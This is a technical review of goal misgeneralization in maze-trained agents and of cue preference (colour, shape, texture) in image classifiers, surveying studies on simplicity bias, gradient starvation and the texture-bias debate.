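With domain randomization, agents learned the intended goal in the corner and keys mazes only when about 10% of training levels were distinguishing levels, but 1% was enough in the dish maze. In the corner maze, all the regret-based methods succeeded with 1%, and some with less. The strongest of these methods could edit levels as well as repeat them, and it calculated the best possible reward exactly. It was robust in all three mazes, even when only 1 in 100,000 levels was a distinguishing level.

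The exact calculation relies on a solver written for these particular mazes. Without it, the program has to estimate the best possible reward in a level from the agent's highest score there so far. In the keys maze, where high scores rarely happen by chance, these estimates were so inaccurate that the level-editing method did worse than domain randomization.

The dish maze is also only a loose analogue of colour against shape. The agent receives yes-or-no grids instead of a colour picture, with one grid marking the cheese and six identical grids marking the dish. The researchers repeated the dish grid to make the dish the easier cue. A yellow object has a similar advantage over a red one because it appears in two colour channels. But the network doesn't have to detect shapes from pixels, so the 1% figure may not apply to images.

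### What the designer still has to know

The adversary still needs distinguishing levels to choose from, and the yellow-line mazes have none. Abdel Sadek and colleagues found that editing could prevent misgeneralization even when the original distribution contained no such levels, but only if the edits could create them. For the yellow-line maze, the designer would have to write a program that can recolour a line or add a gem. The designer no longer has to identify the wrong cue, but must still anticipate that colour might vary.

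The method also needs a reward that is correct in the distinguishing levels. The researchers state this assumption and note that real reward functions may be wrong in such unusual cases. In the yellow-line maze, the designer must decide whether the red line or the yellow gem earns the 10 points. A designer who wants lines can then vary colour, size, position and background together, without knowing which of them the agent would have used. Random coin placement worked this way, since it broke the coin's links to "right" and to "wall" at once.

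Learning can also stall once the adversary selects only levels whose regret the agent can't reduce any further, as *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) shows. Many of the original mazes could be such levels, because the line was invisible in about half of them and the agent had to search for it. The theoretical guarantee is then weaker, limiting what the agent loses by choosing the wrong object only to roughly what it unavoidably loses in the worst mazes. The paper proposes a refinement that continues to train on the remaining levels, and reports that the agent keeps learning where the ordinary method stalls.

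When no distinguishing levels are available before deployment, Abdel Sadek and colleagues point to work on agents that detect an unfamiliar situation and ask an expert what to do, with a penalty for asking. An agent trained only on yellow lines could ask for help when it first met a maze with a yellow gem and a red line. But it would have to notice that the maze was unusual. An agent that sees only the green channel might not, because it would see the yellow gem on a black background but not the red line.

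## Image classifiers given colour and shape as competing cues

A designer who knew in advance which cue a network tends to follow could choose better training levels. This is easier to study in image classifiers, which assign a label to a picture, than in mazes because the network doesn't have to navigate. In experiments where colour and shape predicted the label equally well, as they do in the yellow-line mazes, the classifiers followed colour. They followed shape in experiments where it predicted the label better.

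### Cues that predict the label equally well

*Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (Scimeca, Oh and colleagues, 2021) adapts a psychological test in which people sort cards by a rule that changes without warning. Its pictures come from DSprites, a collection of images, each showing one simple shape on a black background. The images measure 64×64 pixels, like those in the original mazes. The researchers coloured the shapes white, red, green or blue, and used colour, shape, size and orientation as cues, with three values each.

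That makes 81 combinations, but the training set contains only three. All the objects with the first label might be small red squares at one angle, for example, so a network can learn the labels from any one of the four cues. After training, the researchers tested the network on all the combinations and calculated, for each cue $k$, how often the answer agreed with it:

$$\text{acc}_k = \text{average over all combinations of } \Pr[\text{answer} = \text{label implied by cue } k]$$

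A network that follows only colour scores 100% for colour and 33.3% for each other cue, because the other cues agree with colour a third of the time by chance.

Scimeca and colleagues trained a fully connected network, a convolutional network with residual connections (ResNet20) and a vision transformer, which processes an image as a set of patches. All three scored close to 100% for colour. The fully connected network and the transformer scored 33.3% for everything else, while ResNet20 also made some use of size, shape and orientation, in that order. The results hardly changed over ten runs with different initial weights. When the researchers removed colour as a cue, size rather than shape became the preferred cue.

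The researchers repeated the experiment with photographs of faces, using ethnicity, gender and age as the cues. The networks relied most on ethnicity, then gender, then age, but no cue dominated as much as colour had in the first experiment. They connect the reliance on ethnicity with the earlier reliance on colour, since ethnicity is partly visible as skin colour.

The classifiers prefer colour much more consistently than the maze agents of Ramanauskas and Şimşek, whose choices varied with the seed. One reason may be that a classifier has to tell colours apart. If the three training colours are red, green and blue, a network that uses only the red channel can't distinguish green objects from blue ones. A maze agent only has to find the one object in the maze, and a single channel can be enough for that. The choice of channel is therefore less arbitrary for a classifier.

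Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, instead measured whether colour and shape could be decoded from a network's upper layers. Their Trifeature images show one of ten shapes in one of ten colours, filled with one of ten textures. In one experiment, colour and shape both predicted the label perfectly and texture was irrelevant. The researchers trained two convolutional networks, AlexNet and ResNet-50, and froze their weights. They then trained a simple linear classifier, called a decoder, to name an object's colour or shape from the outputs of the upper layers. If the decoder succeeds, the layer contains that information in an easily usable form.

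The decoder identified colour almost perfectly from AlexNet's layers but was considerably less accurate for shape. In two layers, its accuracy for shape was lower than before AlexNet was trained, even though shape predicted every label. When shape and texture were the redundant pair, the decoder was more accurate for shape. The order was the same for ResNet-50.

Decoding shows what information a layer contains, but not which cue determines the network's answer, because a network could represent both cues well and follow only one. Scimeca and colleagues measured the answers directly, so the two studies support each other with different kinds of evidence.

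Hermann and Lampinen also applied their decoder to untrained networks with random weights. Colour was again the easiest feature to decode, followed by shape and then texture. The first maze experiment lacked an independent measure like this, which ranks the cues before training has favoured any of them. Measuring untrained IMPALA and NatureCNN networks in the same way would show whether they start with different rankings. Such a difference might explain some of the disagreement between the maze studies.

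### When shape defines the label

An older paper, *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks* (Ritter, Barrett and colleagues, 2017), reports the best-known result in favour of shape. Its test comes from research on children, who tend to assume that a new word for an object refers to its shape. The researchers tested Inception, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 categories. They gave it pictures of a probe object, a shape match and a colour match, and checked which match produced internal outputs closer to the probe's. For a silver tuning fork, the shape match was a black tuning fork and the colour match was a silver guitar capo.

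The network chose the shape match in 68% of 50 picture sets made for studies of children, and in 97% of 30 sets that the researchers collected from the web. They then trained 15 copies with different seeds, and the average shape bias on the first collection was 0.628, with a standard deviation of 0.049.

Ritter and colleagues describe this variation as large, but on a 50-item test, one standard deviation is two or three answers. A network two standard deviations below the average would still choose shape 53% of the time. The seed mainly affected how strongly a network favoured shape, not whether it did, whereas among the maze agents a different seed could reverse the preference. A network's bias also fluctuated during training by up to three standard deviations, so a single measurement at the end is imprecise. A network's accuracy didn't help to predict its bias, since all 15 were almost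 equally accurate.

Colour is less useful than shape for classifying ImageNet photographs. The category "sports car", for example, includes cars of many colours, so a network that relied on colour would often be wrong. Ritter and colleagues attribute the networks' shape bias partly to the way ImageNet's labels relate to its images. On the first collection, the average shape bias was 0.448 at the start of training, slightly in favour of colour, but the networks soon came to favour shape. On the web pictures, they already favoured shape at the start (0.593 on average).

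In *Learning Inductive Biases with Simple Neural Networks*, Feinman and Lake (2018) trained a small convolutional network to classify coloured polygons on a white background by shape. Colour and texture varied at random within each category. Feinman and Lake then tested whether the network, given shapes, colours and textures it had never seen, treated a shape match as more similar to a probe than a colour match or a texture match. They counted a score of 70% as a substantial shape bias, and the network passed that threshold after training on six examples in each of eight categories.

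This shows how quickly a network can learn that shape matters, but not which cue it would use if either one worked. A second experiment in the same paper comes closer to answering that. When Feinman and Lake labelled the objects by colour, six images, three in each of two categories, were enough for the network to develop a colour bias of 73%. The smallest training sets they list as passing the threshold for shape contained 48 images. They explain the difference by noting that a network can identify a colour from a single pixel.

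Their design also shows how much an untrained network's preference for one cue depends on the way the input encodes the features. They put texture in a fourth channel, separate from red, green and blue, because an untrained network already favoured shape when texture was drawn over the colours. With the separate channel, the untrained network chose shape 38% of the time, colour 42% and texture 20%. They also tried a network that received lists of 20 binary digits for each of the three features instead of images. Before training, it chose all three about equally often.

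Experiments with shape-based labels give little support to Brown and Young's explanation of why their agents favoured shape, because in most of the mazes an agent could earn its reward by following either cue.

### Agents that learned words in simulated rooms

Four years before the first maze test, *Understanding Early Word Learning in Situated Artificial Agents* (Hill, Clark and colleagues, 2017) tested colour against shape in agents trained by reward. The agent saw a simulated 3D room as an 84×84-pixel colour image and received a one-word instruction, such as "pencil" or "blue". The room contained two objects. The agent earned 10 points for bumping into the one that matched the word and lost 10 for bumping into the other.

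Some words were ambiguous. "Dax", for example, always referred to a black pencil, and the agent never encountered any other black objects or pencils. The word could have meant "black", "pencil" or "black pencil", so it was as ambiguous as the maze agent's goal. The researchers then gave the instruction "dax" in a room with a blue pencil and a black fork.

The agent's choice depended on the other words it had learned. An agent taught eight colour words and no shape words chose the colour match, and so did an agent taught eight words of each kind. Only an agent taught 20 shape words and no colour words clearly preferred the shape match. Hill and colleagues suggest that the agent taught equal numbers of both favoured colour because the pixels contain it directly. They also conclude that the shape bias found by Ritter and colleagues probably comes from ImageNet's categories, not from the convolutional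 architecture.

Colour words relied more on the early layers of the agent's visual network, and shape words relied more on the later ones. This fits the idea that extracting shape takes more processing. The reported results cover only the best five of 16 copies trained with different settings, which may hide some variation between agents.

| Study | What the training labels or rewards followed | Stronger cue |
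|---|---|---|
| Scimeca and colleagues | Colour, shape, size and orientation equally | Colour |
| Hermann and Lampinen | Colour and shape equally | Colour (by decoding) |
| Ritter and colleagues | Photo categories, mostly based on shape | Shape |
| Feinman and Lake | Shape alone | Shape |
| Feinman and Lake, second experiment | Colour alone | Colour |
| Hill and colleagues, 8 colour and 8 shape words | Both equally for "dax" | Colour |
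| Hill and colleagues, 20 shape words | Both equally for "dax", shape for all other words | Shape |

Agents that prefer colour in the balanced case may still be able to learn shape. In a companion study, *Grounded Language Learning in a Simulated 3D World* (2017), agents learned from about 90% of the possible pairs of colour and shape words and could combine these familiar words in new ways when tested on the rest, such as "blue ladder". A more recent study, *Human-like compositional learning of visually-grounded concepts using synthetic environments* (2025), uses five colours and five shapes but concentrates on determiners and prepositions. It gives objects random colours and shapes, which removes the ambiguity that "dax" was designed to create.

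### Simplicity and the volume of parameter space

When colour and shape both fit the training data perfectly, networks of very different designs rely on colour. Scimeca and colleagues argue that this happens because colour is the simpler cue and networks have more ways to represent a simple rule than a complex one.

Suppose a network's weights were a string of random binary digits. If following colour requires particular values for 10 of the digits and following shape requires particular values for 12, a random string follows colour with probability 1 in 1,024 and shape with probability 1 in 4,096. Among the strings that follow one or the other, four in five follow colour. A larger difference in complexity, measured here by the number of digits required, would make following shape rarer still.

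The theory behind this puts an upper limit on how often a network with random weights computes a function $f$:

$$P(f) \lesssim 2^{-cK(f)+d}$$

Here $K(f)$ is the length of the shortest description of $f$, and $c$ and $d$ are constants. Nobody can calculate $K$ exactly, so Scimeca and colleagues estimated it by finding the smallest version of ResNet20 that could learn each cue with less than 1% error on the training set. Colour needed about 1,200 weights, size 4,600 and shape 17,600. Orientation needed more than 273,000, the largest network they tried. The full ResNet20 had relied on the cues in this same order.

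But the match covers only four cues, and "simple" here means simple for a residual convolutional network, which makes the explanation partly circular. The formula gives only an upper limit, so it implies that complex functions are rare, but not that every simple function is common. Gradient training also doesn't pick weights at random.

The researchers tested the volume argument more directly by training networks to follow one cue, disturbing their weights and retraining them on the ambiguous data. Networks that followed colour still did so after large disturbances, while those that followed another cue increasingly switched to colour as the disturbance grew. By this measure, colour occupies the largest region of parameter space, followed by shape, size and orientation. The complexity estimates predict the reverse order for shape and size. The test also can't separate volume from speed of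 learning, because a disturbance erases some of what the network had learned, and retraining may favour whichever cue it can relearn fastest.

The forum post *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization* makes a similar argument about agents. In a space with three parameters, fixing one leaves a plane and fixing two leaves only a line, so training should be more likely to end up at a goal that fixes fewer parameters. The post presents this as a guess, and a commenter suggests that the order in which a network learns things may matter more.

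The volume argument fits only some of the maze results. On a black background, a rule based on the red channel is as simple as the same rule based on the green channel, so the argument predicts that agents will split evenly between the two. Ramanauskas and Şimşek found roughly that when they offered agents a red line and a green line. But the argument also predicts that colour should usually beat shape, and Brown and Young found the opposite.

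### A two-feature example

The commenter's suggestion is easier to examine in a very small model. Suppose a classifier receives two numbers, $a$ and $b$, for every picture in one class, and $-a$ and $-b$ for every picture in the other. Either number is enough to identify the class. The classifier multiplies the numbers by two weights and adds the results, which for the first class gives

$$f = w_1a + w_2b$$

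and it chooses the first class if the result is positive.

Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to its effect on the output. With learning rate $\eta$, and with $g$ for how much the training error would fall if the output moved in the right direction, a single step is

$$\Delta w_1 = \eta g a, \qquad \Delta w_2 = \eta g b$$

The factor $\eta g$ is the same for both weights. If they start at zero, they therefore keep the ratio $a:b$ throughout training. The first feature contributes $w_1a$ to the output and the second contributes $w_2b$, so the contributions have the ratio

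$$w_1a : w_2b = a^2 : b^2$$

A feature that is twice as strong as another contributes four times as much, even though both predict the label perfectly. In Brown and Young's model, the diagonal entries of $SS^T$ correspond to $a^2$ and $b^2$.

When a test sets the features against each other, the output is proportional to $a^2 - b^2$, so the stronger feature always determines the choice, even if $a$ is 1.1 and $b$ is 1 and their contributions differ by only 21%. A score close to 100% for colour, like the one Scimeca and colleagues measured, therefore doesn't show how much stronger colour was. Noise in real images would make the choice less consistent.

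Suppose that every picture contains two objects, one of a single pixel and one of sixteen pixels, and that each identifies the class. If all the pixels are equally bright and each has its own weight, every weight grows by the same amount, so the larger object contributes sixteen times as much as the smaller one. The formula gives the same 16 to 1 ratio, with strengths of $\sqrt{16} = 4$ for the larger object and 1 for the single pixel. If the network adds up each object's pixels before applying a weight, the strengths are 16 and 1, and the ratio is 256 to 1. In both cases, the classifier follows the larger object whenever the two disagree.

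Real networks show the same tendency. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) gave ResNet-18, another convolutional network, pictures of a circle and a square whose colours predicted the label. When each colour predicted the label correctly 90% of the time, the network relied more on the larger object, and this bias grew with the difference in size. If the difference was large enough, the network favoured the larger object even when its colour was the less reliable cue.

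In the maze, colour and shape belong to the same object, so the comparison is less direct. Enlarging the goal makes its shape clearer but also adds coloured pixels, which may be why most agents still chose the yellow gem over the red line in mazes with larger objects.

### Gradient starvation

A strong feature can also prevent a network from learning a weaker one. This happens because the usual training error for classifiers, cross-entropy, almost stops changing once the network is confidently right. In the two-feature example, the push on the weights is

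$$g = \frac{1}{1+e^m}$$

where $m$ is the output for the correct class. It starts at 0.5 and shrinks towards zero as $m$ grows. If the steps are small, the output after training time $T$ (the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps) satisfies

$$m + e^m - 1 = (a^2+b^2)\,T$$

The table gives the solutions for $T = 100$, with strengths of 4 and 1 for the two objects.

| Contribution to the output | Trained alone | Trained together |
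|---|---|---|
| Sixteen-pixel object | 7.4 | 7.0 |
| One-pixel object | 4.6 | 0.4 |

A network trained on the single pixel alone learns it well. When the larger object is also present, the pixel contributes less than a tenth as much, because the larger object has already made the network confident. The larger object contributes almost as much with the pixel as without it.

*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term "gradient starvation" for cases where frequent features slow the learning of rare ones. Colour and shape are equally frequent in the yellow-line mazes, so this definition does not directly apply to them. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) extended the idea to features of different strength, and says starvation occurs when making one feature stronger reduces the trained network's response to another.

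One of its experiments uses two crescent-shaped groups of points that a network has to separate. When the groups overlap slightly in the horizontal direction, the network learns a curved boundary that uses both directions. When they are moved just far enough apart for a straight line to separate them, the network ignores the vertical direction almost completely. Longer training doesn't restore the curved boundary, and neither do several standard remedies, such as randomly switching off parts of the network during training. A penalty on large outputs does restore it, by keeping the network from becoming so confident that learning stops.

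The paper proves that starvation occurs for two coupled features of unequal strength, assuming a very wide network that behaves almost linearly during training. The theorem doesn't strictly cover the two-feature example above, because it defines features as separate directions of variation in the data, and two numbers that always change together form a single direction. For the same reason, the penalty on large outputs wouldn't help in that example. It would limit the growth of both weights but leave their ratio at $a:b$. In real images, colour and shape don't vary perfectly together from pixel to pixel, so the penalty might have some effect.

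Starvation resembles the blocking that Brown and Young described in agents trained on two goals in turn.

*RollingQ* (2025) found a related imbalance in transformers that combine sound and video. The input type the network favoured kept receiving larger gradients than the other. The network's attention mechanism, which sets how much weight each input gets, contributes to this imbalance, so the cause isn't exactly the same as in the two-feature example.

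### Where the linear example stops being a guide

The ratio $a^2:b^2$ depends on how the network arranges its weights, even if the network can compute only weighted sums. According to *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Linear Convolutional Networks* (2018), adding fully connected linear layers doesn't change the classifier that training eventually approaches, so the ratio stays the same. The ratio changes in a "diagonal" network, where each input passes through its own chain of weights. Such networks favour solutions that use few inputs, according to the survey *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022).

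Replacing each weight in the example with the square of an adjustable number $u$ shows why. Gradient descent then changes $u$ in proportion to its size, so the stronger feature grows exponentially faster than the weaker one. If the features have strengths of 4 and 1 and training stops when the output reaches 1, the ratio of their contributions is about 44 to 1 when both values of $u$ start at 0.1, and about 1,400 to 1 when they start at 0.01. *A Unifying View on Implicit Bias in Training Linear Neural Networks* (2020) shows the same dependence on architecture in networks that begin by computing the same function and then follow different paths. Theorists still use diagonal networks as a simple model of training, as in *Implicit Bias of (Stochastic) Gradient Descent on Deep Linear Diagonal Networks* (2026).

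The training algorithm also matters. Scimeca and colleagues used Adam for two of their three networks, and Hermann and Lampinen used it for theirs. Adam divides each weight's steps by the typical size of that weight's gradients, so both weights in the two-feature example would grow at about the same rate, and the contributions would have the ratio $a:b$ instead of $a^2:b^2$.

The example also assumes that the two features never disagree in training. If they sometimes do, the training data determine the best weights, and a linear classifier trained for long enough will find them however strong each feature is. Hermann and colleagues tested features that were imperfectly related to the label and found that linear networks were relatively unbiased, while networks with a nonlinear layer relied too much on the stronger feature. Adding more layers increased the bias. Separating the cues in some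 training examples may therefore not remove the stronger cue's advantage in nonlinear networks.

The biggest difference between the example and the maze is that the example supplies both features as ready-made numbers. A linear classifier can recognize a red object anywhere in a picture by adding up the red channel. It can't distinguish a square from a triangle of the same area if both appear at random positions, because over many pictures the two shapes cover each pixel about equally often. To recognize shape, a network has to combine pixels nonlinearly.

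Hermann and Lampinen tested how much this kind of difficulty matters, using strings of binary digits instead of images. A single layer could compute the easy feature, but the hard one required the network to check whether exactly one of two digits was 1. The hard feature's accuracy was fixed at 90%. When the easy feature's accuracy was 80%, the network relied on it more than on the hard one, even though this led to more mistakes. If colour is the easy feature in a maze, an agent could keep following it even after its designer adds some levels where doing so makes the agent miss the reward.

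## Texture against shape in image classifiers, and how far the comparison holds

The best-known cue-conflict test for image classifiers sets shape against texture (the small-scale pattern of a surface) rather than colour. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) showed people and convolutional networks (CNNs) pictures such as a cat with an elephant's skin. People nearly always answered "cat", while the networks usually answered "elephant".

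Other researchers have since disputed how strong this texture bias is, and some deny that it exists. Much of the disagreement is about what a cue-conflict test measures, so it is also relevant to the maze results.

### An elephant's skin on a cat's outline

Geirhos and colleagues began by removing cues from images one at a time. The networks recognized greyscale photographs about as well as colour ones, but did much worse than people on silhouettes and line drawings. The networks may have relied on texture, or they may just never have seen such images in training. Geirhos and colleagues therefore made pictures that look more like photographs and contain both texture and shape.

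They used style transfer, in which a program adjusts a picture until it has the layout of one image and the texture of another. The program measures both with a trained convolutional network. If $F_i(p)$ is the output of filter $i$ at position $p$, the texture measure is the Gram matrix

$$G_{ij} = \sum_p F_i(p)\,F_j(p)$$

which records how strongly each pair of filters responds together. Because it adds up all the positions, it keeps the pattern of the elephant's skin but loses the position of the ears and trunk.

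The researchers combined 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds with 48 photographs of textures, all from 16 categories such as cat, elephant, bottle and clock. Some objects have no distinctive surface, so the "bottle" texture was a photograph of many bottles side by side. All four networks in the study had classified every one of these source pictures correctly. This produced 1,280 combined images, of which 80 had a matching shape and texture and didn't count towards the result. For the others, the researchers calculated

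$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{\text{shape answers}}{\text{shape answers} + \text{texture answers}}$$

| | Shape bias |
|---|---|
| People | 95.9% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% |
| ResNet-50 trained on Stylized-ImageNet | 81% |

The last row comes from a second ResNet-50, trained on Stylized-ImageNet. This dataset contains photographs repainted in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so their textures don't help identify the objects. The researchers used different style-transfer methods for the training and test images, which makes it less likely that the network had only learned the quirks of one method.

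They also trained BagNets, versions of ResNet-50 that can use only small patches of an image, not how the patches fit together. With patches of 9×9 pixels, a BagNet had the right label among its top five guesses for 70% of ordinary ImageNet photographs, but for only 10% of the stylized ones. A network can therefore do fairly well on ImageNet without recognizing whole objects. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that the texture bias comes from the ImageNet data and not from the design of the networks.

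### What makes a network favour texture

Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, tested whether convolutional networks learn texture more easily than shape. They trained new networks on pictures of a large letter made of small copies of another letter. Some networks had to name the large letter (the shape) and others the small one (the texture). AlexNet and ResNet-50 learned the shape at least as accurately as the texture, and AlexNet needed less data and training to learn the shape than the texture.

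The researchers then looked for the cause in the standard ImageNet training procedure, which shows the network a random crop of each photograph. The crop may cover as little as 8% of the photograph's area. A small crop of an elephant still shows its skin but not its outline, so cropping makes shape a less reliable guide. When they trained ResNet-50 on centre crops instead, its shape bias rose from 19.5% to 28.4%. Shrinking the original mazes made shape less reliable in a similar way.

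Other changes to the training images made texture less reliable. The table shows what happened as the researchers added them one after another.

| Training of ResNet-50 | Shape bias | Shape answers | Texture answers | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard random crops | 19.5% | 11.7% | 48.4% | 76.6% |
| + distorted colours | 25.8% | 15.3% | 44.2% | 76.9% |
| + blur | 30.7% | 17.2% | 38.8% | 76.8% |
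| + noise | 36.1% | 20.1% | 35.5% | 75.9% |
| + crops of at least 64% of the photograph | 48.7% | 29.1% | 30.7% | 73.5% |
| + changes applied to more images | 55.2% | 33.3% | 27.1% | 72.0% |
| + three times as much training | 62.2% | 38.3% | 23.3% | 71.1% |

Together, these changes turned a texture bias into a shape bias without painting a false texture on anything.

The network's design mattered much less. Replacing every convolution in a ResNet-50 with attention, the mechanism used in transformers, left the shape bias almost unchanged (20.2%, compared with 23.2% for the convolutional version). The training objective had a modest effect. SimCLR, which learns without labels by matching altered copies of the same photograph, gave a shape bias of 37.0%. But a network trained with labels on the same kinds of altered photographs reached 40.4%, so the alterations seem to matter more than the objective.

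ResNet-50, a convolutional network, can have a shape bias of 20% or 81%, depending on its training images. This weakens Brown and Young's suggestion that convolution explains their agents' preference for shape.

Hermann, Chen and Kornblith also distinguished the cues a network represents from the cues it uses to classify images. They froze networks trained on ImageNet and trained decoders to identify the shape or the texture in the cue-conflict images, where chance accuracy is 6.25%. From AlexNet's last convolutional layer, the decoders identified shape with 77.9% accuracy and texture with 65.6%, even though AlexNet's own classifications followed texture more often than shape. From a late layer of ResNet-50, the accuracies were 66.2% for shape and 80.9% for texture.

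The decoders recovered shape less accurately from the final layers, which turn the features into an answer. These networks therefore contained a good deal of information about shape that had little influence on their answers, so a conflict test alone would not have revealed it.

### Does the test measure a preference for texture?

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) reject the original conclusion. They have three objections to the cue-conflict images and to the way people responded to them.

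The "texture" also contains colours and pieces of outline, so an answer that seems to follow texture may follow one of these instead. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledged part of this in their definition of texture, which allows for small shapes within a repeating pattern, such as the bottles that make up the bottle texture.

Burgert and colleagues also point out that style transfer spreads the texture over the whole picture, including the background, while the shape occupies only part of it. In an earlier control experiment, Geirhos and colleagues cut each texture to fit an object's silhouette and left the background white. People still favoured shape, but the networks' texture bias was less pronounced. Geirhos and colleagues considered these images harder to interpret, but the result suggests that the textured background contributed to the networks' texture bias in the main experiment.

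The remaining objection is that the human participants answered by clicking on icons that showed the outlines of objects, which may have encouraged them to answer by shape. In another control experiment, Geirhos and colleagues told people to ignore shape and choose the texture. These participants' shape bias fell only to about 70%, according to a later paper co-written by Geirhos, but they used the same icons, which may still have influenced their answers. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith calculated that they identified the texture in only 14.2% of the images, so some of the human shape bias may reflect textures that people couldn't recognize.

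Burgert and colleagues propose removing one cue at a time and measuring the remaining accuracy. They cut each photograph into a grid and shuffled the pieces, using a 3×3 grid to disrupt the object's overall shape and a 6×6 grid to disrupt the shape of its parts as well. They reduced texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but largely preserves edges. They removed colour by converting the photographs to greyscale. Twenty people took the same test, this time choosing from a list of words instead of icons. The table shows accuracy on the altered photographs as a share of accuracy on the unaltered ones.

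| | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| Vision transformer | 93.0% | 63.6% | 92.1% | 97.7% |
| CLIP | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

The basic ResNet-50 lost about a fifth of its accuracy when the researchers reduced texture, but almost three quarters when they disrupted local shape. They conclude that these networks depend mainly on local shape, and that better training reduces this dependence. CLIP, which learned by matching images with captions, was most similar to people.

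The comparison between shape and texture isn't even, though. Burgert and colleagues measured how much of each cue their alterations left in a sample of photographs. With nearly the same settings, the smoothing filter left about 52% of the texture, but the 6×6 shuffle left only about 18% of the shape. The filter's weaker effect could explain at least part of the difference between 79.5% and 27.6%. Shuffling also creates false edges where the pieces meet, which could confuse a network apart from any loss of shape. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that their methods don't remove a cue completely and can introduce such artefacts.

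The two sides may also disagree less than their titles suggest. The photographs are 224 pixels wide, so the pieces are about 75 pixels wide in the 3×3 grid and 37 in the 6×6 grid. ResNet-50 performed well with the larger pieces but not with the smaller ones. It seems to need patterns larger than a patch of fur but smaller than a whole animal. This fits the original claim that such networks make little use of an object's overall shape. The choice between calling the patterns they use "texture" or "local shape" is partly a matter of definition.

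More importantly, needing a cue is different from following it when cues conflict. Suppose a network gives 3 points to the category that matches the texture and 2 to the category that matches the shape, then chooses the category with the most points.

| Image | Points | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary elephant | elephant 5 | elephant |
| Elephant without its texture | elephant 2 | elephant |
| Elephant without its shape | elephant 3 | elephant |
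| Cat with an elephant's skin | elephant 3, cat 2 | elephant |

This network would lose no accuracy if either cue disappeared, yet it would have a shape bias of zero. Burgert and colleagues make the same distinction when they say a network may prefer a cue in a conflict because that cue is more salient. Their results are good evidence that ResNet-50 can usually classify images correctly with less texture, but they don't show that it would ignore texture when shape indicates a different class.

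They also applied their method to ResNet-50 networks trained on other kinds of images. Networks trained on everyday photographs relied most on shape, while those trained on medical images relied more on colour and those trained on aerial and satellite images relied more on texture. Because all these networks shared the same architecture, the differences support the view that the data matter more than the architecture.

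### Problems with a ratio

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, raise another problem. Shape bias is a ratio, so it is 80% both for a network that recognizes 80% of shapes and 20% of textures and for one that recognizes 8% and 2%. The ratio can also rise without the network getting better at recognizing shapes. A network that gives shape answers for 20% of images and texture answers for 60% has a shape bias of 25%. If training reduces the texture answers to 5% and the shape answers stay at 20%, its shape bias rises to 80%.

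Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) found evidence of something like this in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*. They generated pairs of pictures that differ only in the arrangement of the same 16 square pieces. One arrangement forms one object, such as a wolf, and the other forms a different object, such as an elephant. A network scores a point only if it names both objects correctly. With nine categories, guessing would succeed about once in 81 pairs.

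Training on stylized images greatly increased networks' shape bias but did little or nothing to improve their scores on this test. The network that reached 81% in the original study may therefore have learned to ignore texture more than it learned to see whole objects as people do. Across 86 networks, shape bias and the new score correlated at 0.64, so each accounts for only about 41% of the variation in the other.

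Kim and colleagues also object to how researchers score the answers. An ImageNet classifier chooses from 1,000 labels, but the cue-conflict test considers only a few categories. If a network's first choice for a cat-shaped image is "rabbit" and its second is "cat", leaving out "rabbit" turns the result into a shape answer. On average, the ImageNet-trained convolutional networks they tested recognized 20% of the shapes and 30% of the textures in the conflict images with a restricted set of labels, but only 4% and 21% with all the labels. From these averages, shape bias would be 40% with the restricted set and 16% with all the labels. The objection is a good one, but removing the restriction makes the networks look more biased towards texture.

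To replace the conflict images, Kim and colleagues built a collection called REFINED-BIAS, which shows shape and texture separately. It has ten categories that people recognize mainly by shape, such as hourglasses, and ten that they recognize mainly by texture, such as strawberries. The score for each cue depends on how highly the network ranks the right label among all its labels:

$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{r_i}$$

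$r_i$ is the rank of the right label for image $i$, so a first place counts as 1 and a second place as ½. A network's preference for texture is its texture sensitivity divided by the sum of the two sensitivities. For ResNet-50, this was 0.49, or almost no preference, compared with 0.77 on the old conflict images.

People also found the new images much clearer, which makes the sensitivities easier to trust. Their agreement about textures was 0.80, compared with 0.29 for the old images, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement.

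But a network can be sensitive to a cue shown by itself without preferring that cue in a conflict. The imaginary network in the table above would score perfectly for both cues and so appear to have no preference. Kim and colleagues argue that their method still measures preference, and does so more accurately because a network can't lose points for failing to recognize a competing cue. They also judge the method partly by whether it gives the results they expected, such as a higher shape preference after training designed to encourage the use of shape. That check is reasonable, but it would be weak evidence for anyone who doubts those expectations.

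### Larger models and models trained with language

Recent large models are generally less biased towards texture than the networks of 2018. Kim and colleagues tested versions of OpenCLIP, which learned from images and captions, and DINOv2, which learned from images without labels. All of them showed a preference for shape on the team's new images, but two of the three OpenCLIP models showed no clear preference on the old ones.

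Doshi and colleagues also found that models of these two kinds scored best. They compared two vision transformers of the same size and similar ImageNet accuracy (about 76% and 75%). The one trained on labels recognized both objects in 24% of the pairs, while SigLIP, which was trained on images and text, recognized both in 78%. ResNet-50 scored 17%. The two transformers were also trained on different data, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain comes from language itself.

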